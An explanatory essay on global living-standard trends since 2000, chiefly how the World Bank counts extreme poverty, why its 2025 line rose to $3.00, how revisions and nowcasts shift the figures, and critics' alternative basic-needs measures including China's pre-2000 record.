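# Have living standards improved since 2000? Extreme poverty, child mortality, internet access, solar costs and cancer death rates

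## What are the five trends, and who measures them?

Living standards cover what people can afford to eat and use, how likely they are to die young, and which services they can reach. No single number measures all of that, so people who argue that life has improved since 2000 tend to cite a handful of statistics, and five of them recur. Fewer people live in extreme poverty, fewer children die, more people use the internet, solar power costs less, and Americans die of cancer at a lower rate.

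A different organization produces each figure. The World Bank estimates extreme poverty, which means living on less than $3.00 per person per day in 2021 international dollars. One of these dollars buys in any country what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people were below that line in 2024. The rates below for the years around 2000 come from the World Bank's *Poverty rates at international poverty lines Part 2*, a table in its World Development Indicators.

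The Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation (UN IGME), a group of United Nations agencies, produces the figures on child deaths. Its *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. According to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), the number has fallen by more than half since 2000. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people used the internet in 2026 (ITU, 2026).

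The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, calculates the levelised cost of electricity from large solar plants, which is lifetime cost divided by lifetime output, both discounted to the present. The American Cancer Society, a charity, reports each year on the US cancer death rate, which is adjusted so that an ageing population does not push it up.

| Series | Producer | In or near 2000 | Recent value | Released |
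|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people in extreme poverty | World Bank | 37.3% in 1999, 33.8% in 2002 | 10.1% in 2024 | September 2026 |
| Deaths of children under five | UN IGME | about 10 million in 2000 | 4.9 million in 2024 | March 2026 |
| Share of people using the internet | ITU | about 6.5% in 2000 | 76% in 2026 | November 2026 |
| Cost of electricity from large solar plants | IRENA | series starts in 2010, at $0.417 per kWh | $0.043 per kWh in 2024 | July 2025 |
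| US cancer death rate, age-standardised | American Cancer Society | about 200 per 100,000 in 2000 (peak of 215 in 1991) | about 142 per 100,000 in 2022 | January 2025 |

The World Bank's table gives extreme poverty rates for 1999 and 2002 but not for 2000. A straight line between them puts the 2000 rate at about 36%, or some 2.2 billion of the 6.1 billion people then alive. Both rates come from an older release than the 10.1% figure, so the comparison with 2000 is approximate. The internet figure for 2000 comes from a release ITU issued in 2015.

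IRENA's solar cost series has no value for 2000, so its 90% fall is measured from 2010. Most claims about cancer death rates count from the 1991 peak, which gives a fall of about 34%, but the fall since 2000 is nearer 29%. The solar and cancer rows come from the 2025 editions of annual reports, and a new edition can revise figures for earlier years as well as add a new year.

Four of the series are global, with solar power measured as a world average for new plants, but the cancer series covers one rich country with good hospitals and a long campaign against smoking. It may be a fair sign of what medicine and public health can do, but it can't simply be combined with the other four to describe how humanity is faring.

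### Ideas needed to read the figures

The number of people in extreme poverty can rise even as the rate falls. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 63.1% in 1999 to 46.5% in 2023, according to the World Bank's table. But the population grew so fast that the number of poor people rose from roughly 420 million to nearly 590 million, calculated from the region's share of the world's poor. People can therefore cite the same table to say that African poverty fell or that it rose. The rate indicates how likely a given person is to be poor, while the number indicates how much poverty is left to relieve.

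The figures also differ in how much they rely on models rather than direct measurement. The American cancer death rate is close to a direct measurement, because the United States registers practically every death. Poverty estimates need household surveys, which many countries run rarely. Usable surveys covered 76.7% of the world's population in 2023 and only 50.4% in 2018, and the World Bank's statisticians estimated the rest. Estimates for earlier decades rely mostly on modelling. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, traces the world rate back to about 60% in 1950 by making strong assumptions about how far economic growth reached the poor. Mahler calls the result a useful approximation and warns of significant uncertainty in the early decades.

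Producers also often revise figures for past years when they release a new version, or vintage, of a data series. In March the World Bank (2026) put the number of extremely poor people in 2024 at 847 million. By September its figure for the same year was 22.5 million lower, mainly because a new survey in South Asia had replaced an extrapolation. This revision did not reflect a change in anyone's living conditions. Neither did a much larger one in June 2025, when the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 and, as Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains, its count of the poor rose by 125 million.

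Such revisions are easy to mistake for real changes. UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the number of extremely poor people in 2026 at 826 million, while the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts it at 811 million; the UN page apparently uses an earlier set of estimates. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) lists the totals for child deaths as agencies first announced them: 4.9 million for 2022, 4.8 million for 2023 and 4.9 million for 2024. These seem to show a fall and then a rise, but each total comes from a different set of estimates. Only figures for several years from the same set can show whether deaths really rose.

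The September revision moved the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points. That is small compared with the fall of about 26 points since 2000, but a change of that size can greatly affect comparisons over a year or two.

The most recent years often have no survey yet, so statisticians publish a nowcast, an estimate projected from other data such as economic growth. The World Bank's nowcast of the poverty rate for 2026 is 9.8%, based on growth projections from June. Its March nowcast for the same year, based on projections from January, was 10.0%. The World Bank's statement that the poverty rate has not changed since 2019 compares a nowcast for 2026 with a 2019 value that its statisticians also class as a projection, because surveys around that year covered less than half the population of the poorer economies. The statement may well be right, but neither figure is based on full survey data.

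A counterfactual is what would have happened without the cause being judged. Nobody can observe it, so it always depends on an assumption. In the same World Bank report, for example, statisticians extended the 2000–13 trend to 2026 and got 243 million fewer poor people than in their nowcast. A rough calculation by hand gives a similar result. Between 2000 and 2013 the poverty rate fell from about 36% to 15.6%, or by some 6% of its own level each year. Thirteen more years at that pace would have brought it to just under 7% in 2026. That is about 560 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, compared with 811 million in the nowcast.

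The arithmetic is correct, but it is unclear whether the old pace could have continued. Much of it came from China, where a billion people were extremely poor in 1990 and almost none were by 2015. After that, poverty in other countries would have had to fall as fast as it had in China. The 243 million is the distance from an extension of the earlier trend, not a count of people whom a particular policy failed.

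The last distinction is between outcome measures, which record how people's lives go, and means measures, which record things that may improve them. Deaths are outcomes. Poverty is usually treated as one too, though money is itself a means, and the World Bank chose its line partly because people below it tend to go without enough food or shelter. Internet use and solar costs are means. Cosmas Luckyson Zavazava, who directs ITU's development bureau, described the task ahead as turning access into connections that can improve people's lives. The share of humanity online rose from 6.5% to 76%, one of the fastest changes in the table, but that alone doesn't show whether anyone is better off. If cheap power and internet access have helped to cut poverty or deaths, listing them as separate gains counts part of the same improvement twice.

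### How the figures became an argument

International bodies had collected statistics on poverty and child deaths for decades before many people used them to argue about whether the world was improving. The Millennium Development Goals contributed a lot to that change. World leaders adopted the Millennium Declaration at the United Nations in September 2000, and the UN then drew up goals with numerical targets for 2015. Governments were to halve the share of people in extreme poverty and cut the under-five mortality rate (deaths before age five per 1,000 live births) by two-thirds, both from 1990 levels. The goals also included an indicator for internet users.

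By the World Bank's estimates at the time, the world met the Millennium Development Goals' poverty target about five years early. It missed the target for child mortality, which fell by roughly half. The 1990 baseline made the targets easier to meet, because it counted ten years of progress made before the goals were set. In 2015 the Sustainable Development Goals replaced them, with the more ambitious aim of ending extreme poverty by 2030. The new goals also set a maximum under-five mortality rate for every country, and 60 countries now risk missing that target, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). Those countries are home to 42% of the world's children under five.

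Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician and professor of international health, brought the numbers to a wide audience with a 2006 talk that millions of people watched online. He showed countries as bubbles moving over the decades towards longer lives and smaller families. He also wrote *Factfulness* with Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund, and it appeared in 2018, a year after his death. Max Roser, an economist at Oxford, founded Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends in areas such as health, income and energy. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, used many such charts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and credited the gains to reason, science and humanism. That is a claim about causes, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

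None of the three sources ran the surveys. The chart in Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026), for example, presents the World Bank's estimates after some processing. Agreement between a popular book, a website and a World Bank report is therefore weak confirmation, since they may all rely on the same household interviews.

People who argue that life is improving point first to the size of the change. Around 2000 more than a third of humanity was extremely poor, and now a tenth is. Child deaths have halved even though the world has more people. The World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* reports that when people now in their seventies were born, six in ten people lived in extreme poverty. Proponents can still think the world is awful, as Roser does. He has long maintained that it is also much better than it was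 and can be much better still. Proponents worry that people who overlook the gains will give up on the methods that produced them.

People who argue carefully that life is getting worse accept most of these numbers but dispute what they add up to. Some argue that the period of improvement is over. The World Bank itself says that progress against extreme poverty has stalled and that, without stronger economic growth per person, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today. Others argue that the gains were concentrated in a few countries or too small to lift many people out of poverty. Without China and India, the fall in extreme poverty looks much smaller, and 3.7 billion people still live on less than $8.30 a day. Still others point to problems that the five series don't measure, such as war and climate change.

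Some of the evidence for decline needs as much care as the evidence for progress. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% between 1990 and 2026, while that of the extreme poor rose by only 10%, from $1.80 to $1.95 a day. Anyone whose consumption passes $3.00 a day leaves the group, so the group's average can never exceed $3.00, however many people escape. The comparison is therefore a good description of how poor the remaining poor are, but a bad guide to what happened to the people who were poor in 1990, hundreds of millions of whom are no longer in the group.

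The two sides disagree more about which years, countries and parts of life should count than about the data. For many people, the pessimistic reading is accurate where they live. Mahler finds that more than half of the world's extremely poor people live in countries where extreme poverty has increased over the past ten years.

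## How is extreme poverty counted, and how far has it fallen?

The World Bank estimates how much each person in the world consumes in a day, sets a poverty line, and calculates how many people fall below it. The Bank can revise the consumption estimates and the line independently, and in June 2025 it revised both. The new estimates showed the world's poorest people consuming more than previously thought, but the line rose by enough that more people counted as extremely poor.

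### From household interviews to a world total

The calculation starts with national surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of households and ask what people eat, buy and use. High-income countries generally ask about income after taxes and benefits instead. Consumption is a better measure in poor countries, because a farming family may earn almost no cash and still eat every day. Statisticians estimate what home-grown food would have cost at a market and include it in the family's consumption. They then divide the household's total equally among its members, including children, according to Our World in Data's *Number of people living in extreme poverty* (2025). By March 2026 the database held more than 2,500 sets of survey results from 172 economies, according to the World Bank's *Data Updates*.

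Suppose a family of five consumes goods worth 280 units of its local currency a day, at 2021 prices. To compare the family with others abroad, the World Bank uses purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that reflect what money buys in each country. They are based on prices that an international programme collected in 176 countries. If 20 units of the currency buy what one dollar bought in the United States in 2021, the family consumes $14 a day, or $2.80 each, and all five count as extremely poor. Dividing the total equally can mislead, since a father may eat well while his daughters go hungry.

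The results also depend on how interviewers ask about consumption. *Constructing Comparable Global Poverty Trends* (Mahler, Foster and colleagues, 2025) explains that families can keep a diary or answer from memory, questions can cover the past week or the past month, and interviewers can ask about rice in general or about brown and white rice separately. Redesigned surveys have at times raised measured consumption by more than 50%. In India, changing the recall periods alone lowered the measured poverty rate for 2011–12 from 22.9% to 16.2% at the old $2.15 line, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Some households are also less likely than others to take part, as the World Bank's *Acquiring household survey data* warns, and household surveys miss homeless people.

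Countries run their surveys in different years, so statisticians have to adjust the results to a common year. If the family was interviewed in 2019, the World Bank's statisticians estimate its consumption in 2024 from economic growth since then. They use growth in GDP per person for low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and growth in household spending from the national accounts for richer ones. For consumption surveys they count only 70% of this growth, because they assume households probably save the rest. If GDP per person grew by 11%, they raise everyone's estimated consumption by 7.7%, which moves each member of the family from $2.80 to $3.02. The statistics then show five people leaving extreme poverty, based on this estimate rather than a new interview.

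This step assumes that consumption grew at the same rate for rich and poor. If most of the growth went to people in cities, the family may still be living on $2.80.

When the year in question falls between two surveys, the statisticians use both and give more weight to the nearer one. The World Bank's methodology handbook expresses this as

P = [P₁ × (t₂ − t) + P₂ × (t − t₁)] ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

where t is the year in question, t₁ and t₂ are the survey years, and P₁ and P₂ are the poverty rates that the two surveys imply for year t. If t falls two years after the first survey and one year before the second, the weights are one third and two thirds. Rates of 30% and 24% would then give 26%.

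The world total is the sum of the national totals. About 47 economies, with less than 3% of the world's population, have no usable data. The World Bank used to assign each of them the average poverty rate for its region. Since its September 2025 update, the World Bank (2025) has predicted their poverty from a few variables that nearly every economy reports. The change raised the world rate slightly, because countries without data tend to be poorer than their neighbours.

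Under the coverage rule, a region has enough surveys for a given year if at least half its people live in countries with a survey within three years of that year. For the world figure, surveys must also cover at least half the people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. The World Bank (2025) adds a break at 2020, so surveys from after the pandemic began don't count towards earlier years, and surveys from before it don't count towards later ones. That probably helps to explain why 2019 lacks coverage. India's government ran no consumption survey for a decade after 2011–12 (Data For India, *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India*), and its 2022–23 survey doesn't count towards 2019 because it came after the break.

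Sub-Saharan Africa, where most extremely poor people live, has struggled to meet even the low requirement that recent surveys cover half of a region's people. In the June 2025 release, surveys covered 48.8% of the region's people for 2022. A new survey from Nigeria then raised coverage to 56.7% for 2024. The region now meets the requirement, but more than four in ten of its people still live in countries whose surveys are out of date or missing.

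Nowcasts follow the same steps but use growth forecasts instead of recorded growth. The World Bank first published them on its poverty platform in September 2024. They can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the economy. In March 2026 the World Bank corrected its regional and world figures for 2026 two days after releasing them, because of an error in the estimates for countries without surveys.

### How the World Bank chooses the line

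The line is meant to reflect what the poorest countries regard as poverty. For the 2025 revision, the World Bank compiled 1,747 national poverty lines from 163 countries and chose the one closest to 2021 for each country. Many countries set several lines, for different regions or household sizes, so the Bank's statisticians worked backwards from each country's official poverty rate to get a line in dollars, rather than converting the national lines directly.

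Our World in Data gives Ethiopia as an example. The Ethiopian government reported that 23.5% of its people were poor in 2015, using a poverty line in birr, the national currency. The World Bank had estimated how consumption was distributed among Ethiopians that year, in 2021 international dollars. By that estimate, 23.5% of them consumed $2.59 a day or less. This amount is Ethiopia's harmonised line, the line that gives the official poverty rate when applied to the World Bank's data.

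The World Bank had such lines for 23 low-income countries, ranging from about $1.50 to $5.00 a day. The median was $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. With 23 countries, the median is the twelfth-lowest line, so the world's poverty line depends heavily on a few countries near the middle. The Democratic Republic of Congo could double its line of $1.48 without changing the median, but a country at $3.04 that raised its line could increase the median and therefore the number of people worldwide who count as extremely poor.

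### Why the line rose in 2025

The World Bank first used an international poverty line in 1990, when it was $1 a day in 1985 prices. By 2022, after several updates, the line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. It then rose about 40%, to $3.00 in 2021 prices. American prices rose only 11% between 2017 and 2021, so adjusting for inflation alone would have given $2.38.

Most of the remaining rise came from better surveys. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) explains that many poorer countries had begun to measure household consumption more fully. In the low-income group, these were mostly West African countries, whose new surveys better recorded non-food spending. Because the new surveys recorded higher consumption, governments raised their national poverty lines to match, and the median rose. The World Bank therefore argues that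 the new line reflects a better measure of the cost of basic needs rather than a more generous definition of poverty.

Estimates of consumption also rose. India's 2022–23 survey found more consumption than earlier methods had, and the new price data suggested that living in poor countries cost less than statisticians had thought. The estimate for a person at the top of the world's poorest tenth rose from $2.34 a day in 2017 dollars to $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars, which buys about 16% more.

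Our World in Data calculated how each change affected the 2024 count. The old estimate was roughly 690 million people. With the new consumption figures and a line raised only for inflation, to $2.38, it would have fallen to about 540 million, or less than 7% of humanity. Raising the line further, to $3.00, added some 277 million people and brought the total to 817 million, 125 million more than the old estimate.

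Neither 540 million nor 817 million is clearly the right number. The $2.38 line has the same purchasing power as the old one, so it suits anyone who wants a fixed standard. But it applies a standard based on older surveys to consumption measured by newer, fuller ones, so some people would drop out of the count only because interviewers had asked better questions. The $3.00 line avoids this problem where surveys have improved. Where a country still uses an old questionnaire, the count may be too high, because the line is higher but the survey doesn't record the extra consumption.

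The choice of poverty line matters less for the trend, because the World Bank recalculates the whole series whenever it changes the line. A higher line raises the starting figure as well as the latest one.

### How far has the rate fallen?

In 1990, 43% of the world's people lived below the extreme poverty line of $3.00 a day. By 2000 the rate was about 36%, but the population had grown by more than 800 million, so the number of poor people fell only from roughly 2.3 billion to 2.2 billion. The rate then fell much faster, to 15.6% in 2013. By 2024 it was 10.1%, or 824 million people, about 1.4 billion fewer than in 2000. The nowcast for 2026 is 9.8%. Most of the fall since 2000 came before 2013, and *Beyond the Headcount*, by Nguyen, Yonzan and colleagues, also finds slower and more uneven progress after that year.

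Some of this fall could be an illusion if better surveys record more consumption. Viet Nam is the clearest example. Its recorded poverty rate dropped from 17.6% in 2008 to 5.2% in 2010, but between those years its statisticians began counting durable goods and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Mahler and colleagues worked backwards from the 2010 survey, using growth from the national accounts, and estimated a rate of 6.4% for 2008. By that estimate, the change in method accounts for about 11 of the 12 percentage points.

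China made a similar change in 2013. The official world poverty rate fell by 2.4 percentage points that year, but by only 1.0 or 1.1 points in two of the series that Mahler and colleagues corrected for such breaks. More than half of the official fall that year was therefore probably artificial. That would also overstate the 20-point fall over 2000–13 by around 1.3 points, making the pace that the World Bank extended to 2026 slightly too fast.

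Mahler and colleagues corrected every country's data in three different ways, and the long fall in the global extreme poverty rate remained largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the fall does not come from redesigned surveys. It is weaker evidence on whether growth reaches the poor as assumed, because the corrections also use national accounts growth to fill the gaps between surveys.

The corrections matter more for Sub-Saharan Africa. The region's poverty rate fell slightly between 2014 and 2019 in the official series, but rose slightly in all three corrected series. It then increased during the pandemic and stagnated afterward, so the corrected rate was higher in 2024 than in 2014.

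### How much of the fall happened in China and India?

Extreme poverty has also become much less common outside China. Our World in Data's *Was the global decline of extreme poverty only due to China?* reports that, excluding China, the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 33% in 1990 to 12% in 2025. With China included, it fell from 43% to 10%.

China's role is larger when measured by the number of people who left extreme poverty, which was about 940 million in China. Outside China, the population grew from about 4.2 billion to 6.8 billion, so the two rates imply that the number of poor people fell from roughly 1.4 billion to 0.8 billion. By this rough arithmetic, China accounts for almost two-thirds of the net reduction since 1990.

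India accounts for much of the rest. According to the Press Information Bureau, the number of Indians living on less than $3.00 a day fell by about 270 million, from 344 million in 2011–12 to 75 million in 2022–23, though economists dispute how comparable the Indian surveys are. The count for the whole world fell by a little under 290 million between 2013 and 2022.

The estimate of progress outside both countries depends on how many Indians were poor in 1990. If there were at least as many as in 2011–12, which seems safe to assume, then all other countries together reduced their number of poor people by at most about 300 million in 35 years. Their population grew from 3.3 billion to 5.3 billion over the same period, so their poverty rate fell from at most 31% to about 14%. A child born there would still be substantially less likely to be poor, but this is a much smaller achievement than the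 world total suggests.

### Where do extremely poor people live?

The June 2025 release lets readers compare regions under the old poverty line and the new one. This table shows the World Bank's figures for 2022.

| Region | Survey coverage | Rate at $2.15 (2017 dollars) | Rate at $3.00 (2021 dollars) | People below $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 48.8% | 37.0% | 45.5% | 559 million |
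| South Asia | 84.1% | 9.7% | 7.3% | 142 million |
| East Asia and Pacific | 94.4% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 54 million |
| Middle East and North Africa | 66.7% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 37 million |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 90.0% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 34 million |
| Other high-income countries | 90.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 8 million |
| Europe and Central Asia | 93.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 5 million |
| World | 82.5% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 838 million |

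The revision raised the extreme poverty rate everywhere except in South Asia, where India's new survey lowered it by more than the higher poverty line raised it. Two-thirds of the world's extremely poor people lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has the least survey coverage, so the estimates are least certain for the region that contributes most to the world total.

In September 2025 the World Bank moved Afghanistan and Pakistan from South Asia into the Middle East group, which makes South Asia look less poor and the Middle East poorer in later releases than in the table. In the September 2026 release, only Sub-Saharan Africa and the enlarged Middle East group have rates of 5% or more. Poverty is rising in the Middle East group.

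In 2000, about a quarter of the world's extremely poor people lived in Sub-Saharan Africa or in fragile states elsewhere, according to the World Bank. By 2025, more than three-quarters did. Applied to the world totals, those shares imply that the number of extremely poor people in these places rose from about 550 million to more than 600 million, while the number everywhere else fell from around 1.65 billion to about 200 million or fewer.

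About half of all extremely poor people live in just eight countries. Mahler finds that only one of them, India, has reduced poverty substantially over the past decade. Poverty has fallen modestly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania, and risen in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. The World Bank expects extreme poverty to remain concentrated, projecting that by 2030 some 87% of extremely poor people will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in fragile or conflict-affected countries, or both, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), a Peruvian news summary of the bank's latest report.

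### Four estimates for the same year

The World Bank has published four figures for 2024, all using the $3.00 poverty line, so any differences between them come from the data and methods.

| Release | Extreme poverty in 2024 | Number of people | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10.0% | 817 million | First figure at the new line, still a nowcast |
| September 2025 | 10.3% | 839 million | New survey in Nigeria |
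| March 2026 | 10.4% | 847 million | New survey in Pakistan |
| September 2026 | 10.1% | 824 million | New survey in India |

Nigeria's survey helped raise the estimated rate for Western and Central Africa from 32.8% to 35.7%, which added 15.6 million people. The World Bank reported that the estimate for the enlarged Middle East region rose from 11.8% to 14.4%, or by 21 million people, after Pakistan supplied its first survey since the one for 2018. The world total rose by only 8 million, so revisions elsewhere must have offset more than half of the increases in these two regions.

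The downward revision in September 2026 came from India's 2023–24 survey. *Reproducibility package for India’s Long-Term Poverty Trend, 2011-12 To 2023-24* (Lestani, Devpura and colleagues, 2026) had already used that survey to update India's figures in April. The survey's questions closely resembled those of the 2022–23 survey, so a change in method is unlikely to explain much of the revision.

In all three cases, a survey replaced a projection for a very populous country. The projections seem to have been too optimistic about Nigeria and Pakistan and too pessimistic about India, which suggests that growth in the national accounts is an unreliable guide to how the poorest people in a country are doing. The errors partly cancelled out in the world total. The June 2025 nowcast is closer to the latest figure than either estimate in between, but that looks like luck.

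The four figures differ by up to 30 million people, or 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the decline the World Bank now projects between 2024 and 2026. The uncertainty is probably greater than 30 million, because revisions reveal errors only in countries with new surveys. As of September 2025, the World Bank had no estimate for Afghanistan at its international poverty lines. Interviewers also can't easily visit households in a country at war.

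## Would a different poverty line tell a different story?

About 36% of the world's people lived below the World Bank's $3.00 line in 2000, and about 10% do now. Some critics think the line is too low to mean much, or that it relies on prices poor people don't pay. Others suspect part of the fall came from new surveys, or point out that people who are still poor have gained very little.

### Higher poverty lines

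The $3.00-a-day line is much less than a healthy diet costs, according to Our World in Data, and the World Bank calls it an extremely low bar. Since 2017 the Bank has also published two higher lines, set in the same way from the national poverty lines of less poor countries. A line of about $30 a day represents how high-income countries define poverty, according to Our World in Data's *Poverty* (2026).

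| Daily line (2021 dollars) | Typical of | People below it in 2000 | People below it recently |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | Low-income countries | 36%, or 2.2 billion | 9.8%, or 811 million (2026) |
| $4.20 | Lower-middle-income countries | at least 2.2 billion | about 18%, or 1.5 billion (2024) |
| $8.30 | Upper-middle-income countries | roughly two-thirds, or 4 billion | nearly half, or 3.7 billion (2026) |
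| $30 | High-income countries | at most 6.1 billion | 80%, or about 6.5 billion (2024) |

Several of these figures are rough calculations. In 2024 a tenth of humanity lived on less than $3.00 a day and half on less than $9.20. If consumption between those points follows a log-normal curve, the usual approximation, about 18% lived on less than $4.20. In 2000 a larger share, and more people, lived on less than $3.00, so both the share and the number below $4.20 have fallen since then.

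The share of people living on less than $8.30 a day has fallen since 2000, but the number has hardly changed. The 2000 number is an estimate from fitting the same curve to the 36% of people below $3.00 and an average consumption of about $14 a day, and it could be wrong by several hundred million. The World Bank reported in 2024 that the number of people below the previous version of this line, $6.85 a day in 2017 dollars, had barely changed since 1990 because the population had grown.

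At $30 a day, the number of people in poverty has certainly risen, since more people live below that line today than were alive in 2000. Their share of the world's population has probably fallen by a few percentage points. An older Our World in Data article put the share at 84%, but it used 2017 dollars, which buy about a tenth more than the dollars used for the current 80% figure. The drop from 84% to 80% therefore doesn't measure progress.

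The difference between shares and numbers was central to a public argument in 2019. In *An Open Letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates)*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel (2019) objected to how both men had presented the fall in poverty. He favoured a line of about $7.40 a day in 2011 dollars, which he said people need for basic nutrition and a normal life expectancy. At that line, the number of poor people rose from 3.2 billion in 1981 to 4.2 billion in 2013, while the share fell from 71% to 58%. Max Roser and Joe Hasell of Our World in Data replied that the share had fallen whichever line one chose. In Noahpinion's *Against Hickelism*, the economics writer Noah Smith added that poverty had fallen in every region at $5.50 a day.

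Both sides' numbers were correct because the world's population grew by more than two billion over those years. But despite economic growth, more than half of humanity still lacked a modest standard of living, which is easy to miss when looking only at the lowest poverty line.

In LSE's *Challenging UN good news*, Hickel also accused the World Bank of turning a rise in poverty into a fall by changing its poverty line around 2000. The World Bank says a separate revision in 2025 left the long-run trends much the same.

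The case for keeping a very low line is that a high one groups together people with very different living standards. If $30 a day were the only line, someone who went from living on $2 a day to $20 would be counted as poor both times. That seems to justify publishing several lines, as the World Bank does, but not quoting only the lowest.

### What a basic diet costs

The World Bank converts currencies with purchasing power parities, which cover prices across the whole economy, including air fares and restaurant meals. If electronics get cheaper while rice gets more expensive, a general price index may stay the same even though a poor family can afford less. The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge therefore argued in 2010 for lines based on what basic needs cost in each country. Development Initiatives reports that Reddy thinks nobody should use these parities to set an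 extreme poverty line.

Martin Ravallion, the economist behind the World Bank's original dollar-a-day line, replied that poor people change what they buy when prices change. A fixed basket can therefore cost more than they really need to spend. The economic historian Robert Allen accepted the point but thought Ravallion had exaggerated it, and proposed a method that allows for such switching. For each country, a computer searches for the cheapest combination of foods that meets a set of nutritional minimums:

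minimise Σ pᵢqᵢ, subject to Σ aᵢⱼqᵢ ≥ bⱼ for every nutrient j

Here pᵢ is the price of food i, qᵢ is the quantity eaten, aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient j in one unit of that food, and bⱼ is the minimum requirement for nutrient j. If sorghum becomes cheaper than rice, the solution shifts towards sorghum.

Allen tried four sets of nutritional minimums. The lowest required only 1,700 calories a day. The next required 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat, but people whose diets meet only those minimums develop many deficiencies. Allen preferred a "basic diet" that adds iron and five vitamins, at half the levels recommended in India. The fourth, with six more vitamins and minerals, required implausible amounts of food. He added the cost of clothing, heating and three square metres of housing to the cost of the diet.

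The resulting poverty lines differ widely. In 2011 the basket cost $1.74 a day in Zimbabwe, $3.19 in Egypt and $4.02 in France, in international dollars, which are meant to buy the same amount in every country. This is fairly strong evidence that a single line doesn't represent the same standard of living everywhere.

In *Global extreme poverty*, Michail Moatsos extended the method to nearly every country and back to 1820. He used food prices that the International Labour Organization collected each October until 2008. These prices weren't detailed enough for the full basic diet, so he calculated the cost of the simpler calorie, protein and fat diet and scaled it up using Allen's results. He estimated the cost of housing and other non-food needs from the share of spending that goes to food. Our World in Data (2026) publishes his series next to the old $1.90 line.

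By this measure, about a quarter of the world's population was extremely poor in 2001, and a tenth, or 764 million people, in 2018. The regional figures fell as follows.

| Region | 2000 | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 50% | 41% | 37% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 35% | 23% | 10% |
| East Asia | 29% | 17% | 5% |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet Union | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 12% | 8% | 7% |

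The pattern is much the same as in the World Bank's figures, with fast progress in Asia and slow progress in Africa. In Kenya the poverty rate fell only from 65% to 61%, and in Nigeria from 71% to 62%. The basic needs lines also count some people in rich countries as extremely poor, including 4.9 million in the United States in 2018.

The estimates are weaker after 2008, when the food price data end and Moatsos assumes that food costs moved with each country's general consumer price index. The method was meant to avoid that kind of assumption. Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan, writing for LSE (2024), used separate price data from Allen to estimate a world poverty rate of 17% in 2011, and doubted that it had improved much since. They pointed to UN figures on moderate and severe food insecurity, which rose from 23% of people in 2014 to 30% in 2020. This evidence is a reason to be cautious about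 the 10% figure for 2018. But the UN measure also includes people who had to settle for a worse diet, so it can't show how many couldn't afford a bare subsistence basket.

The critics' own series still falls during the 2000s. Their main disagreement with the World Bank is about the two decades before.

A commission led by the economist Tony Atkinson recommended that the World Bank use basic needs estimates alongside its own and estimate the total error in its global figures. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* criticizes the Bank for not estimating that error. It also notes that many national statistics offices adjust their poverty lines for local prices and household type, while the Bank applies a single line to the whole world.

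### China before 2000

Hickel and his co-authors estimate in *Currency*'s *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* that the world's basic needs poverty rate fell from 23% in 1980 to 17% in 2011, a far smaller decline than the World Bank's figures show. The difference between the two declines depends heavily on China.

At the old $1.90 line, 88% of Chinese people were extremely poor in 1981. Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalist reforms and extreme poverty in China*, found that the rate averaged only 5.6% from 1981 to 1990 because the state kept food and housing very cheap. When the government removed price controls in the early 1990s, the cost of the basic-needs basket rose from $0.35 a day in 1990 to $2.70 in 1995. The poverty rate rose to 68%, then fell to about 5% by 2018. If they are right, much of China's progress since 2000 reversed a rise in poverty during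 the 1990s.

The main doubt, which Moatsos had raised in his earlier work, is whether people could buy what they needed at the official prices, since goods may have been unavailable. His method also calculates housing and fuel costs as a mark-up on food, so very low food prices make them look cheap too. When he instead applied the implied non-food prices of 1995 to earlier years, nearly everyone in China before the reforms counted as poor. He averaged the two results, which put the poverty rate at 42% in 1990.

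In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors defend the low estimate with evidence on how people lived. In 1981, 60 of every 1,000 Chinese children died before the age of five, compared with 163 in India and 117 in Indonesia, although China was the poorest of the three by the $1.90 line. They also cite historical work suggesting that rationing got food to people.

This is good evidence that the $1.90 line overstated hardship in China relative to its neighbours, but weaker evidence that the poverty rate was near zero. China's food supply in 1981 was only 3% above what it needed to give everyone 2,100 calories a day, and rural clinics may have done as much as cheap grain to keep child mortality low. The same test casts doubt on the peak of 68%. UN estimates show that child mortality in China fell by about a third between 1990 and 2000, which would be surprising if most of the population had suddenly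 lost the means to subsist.

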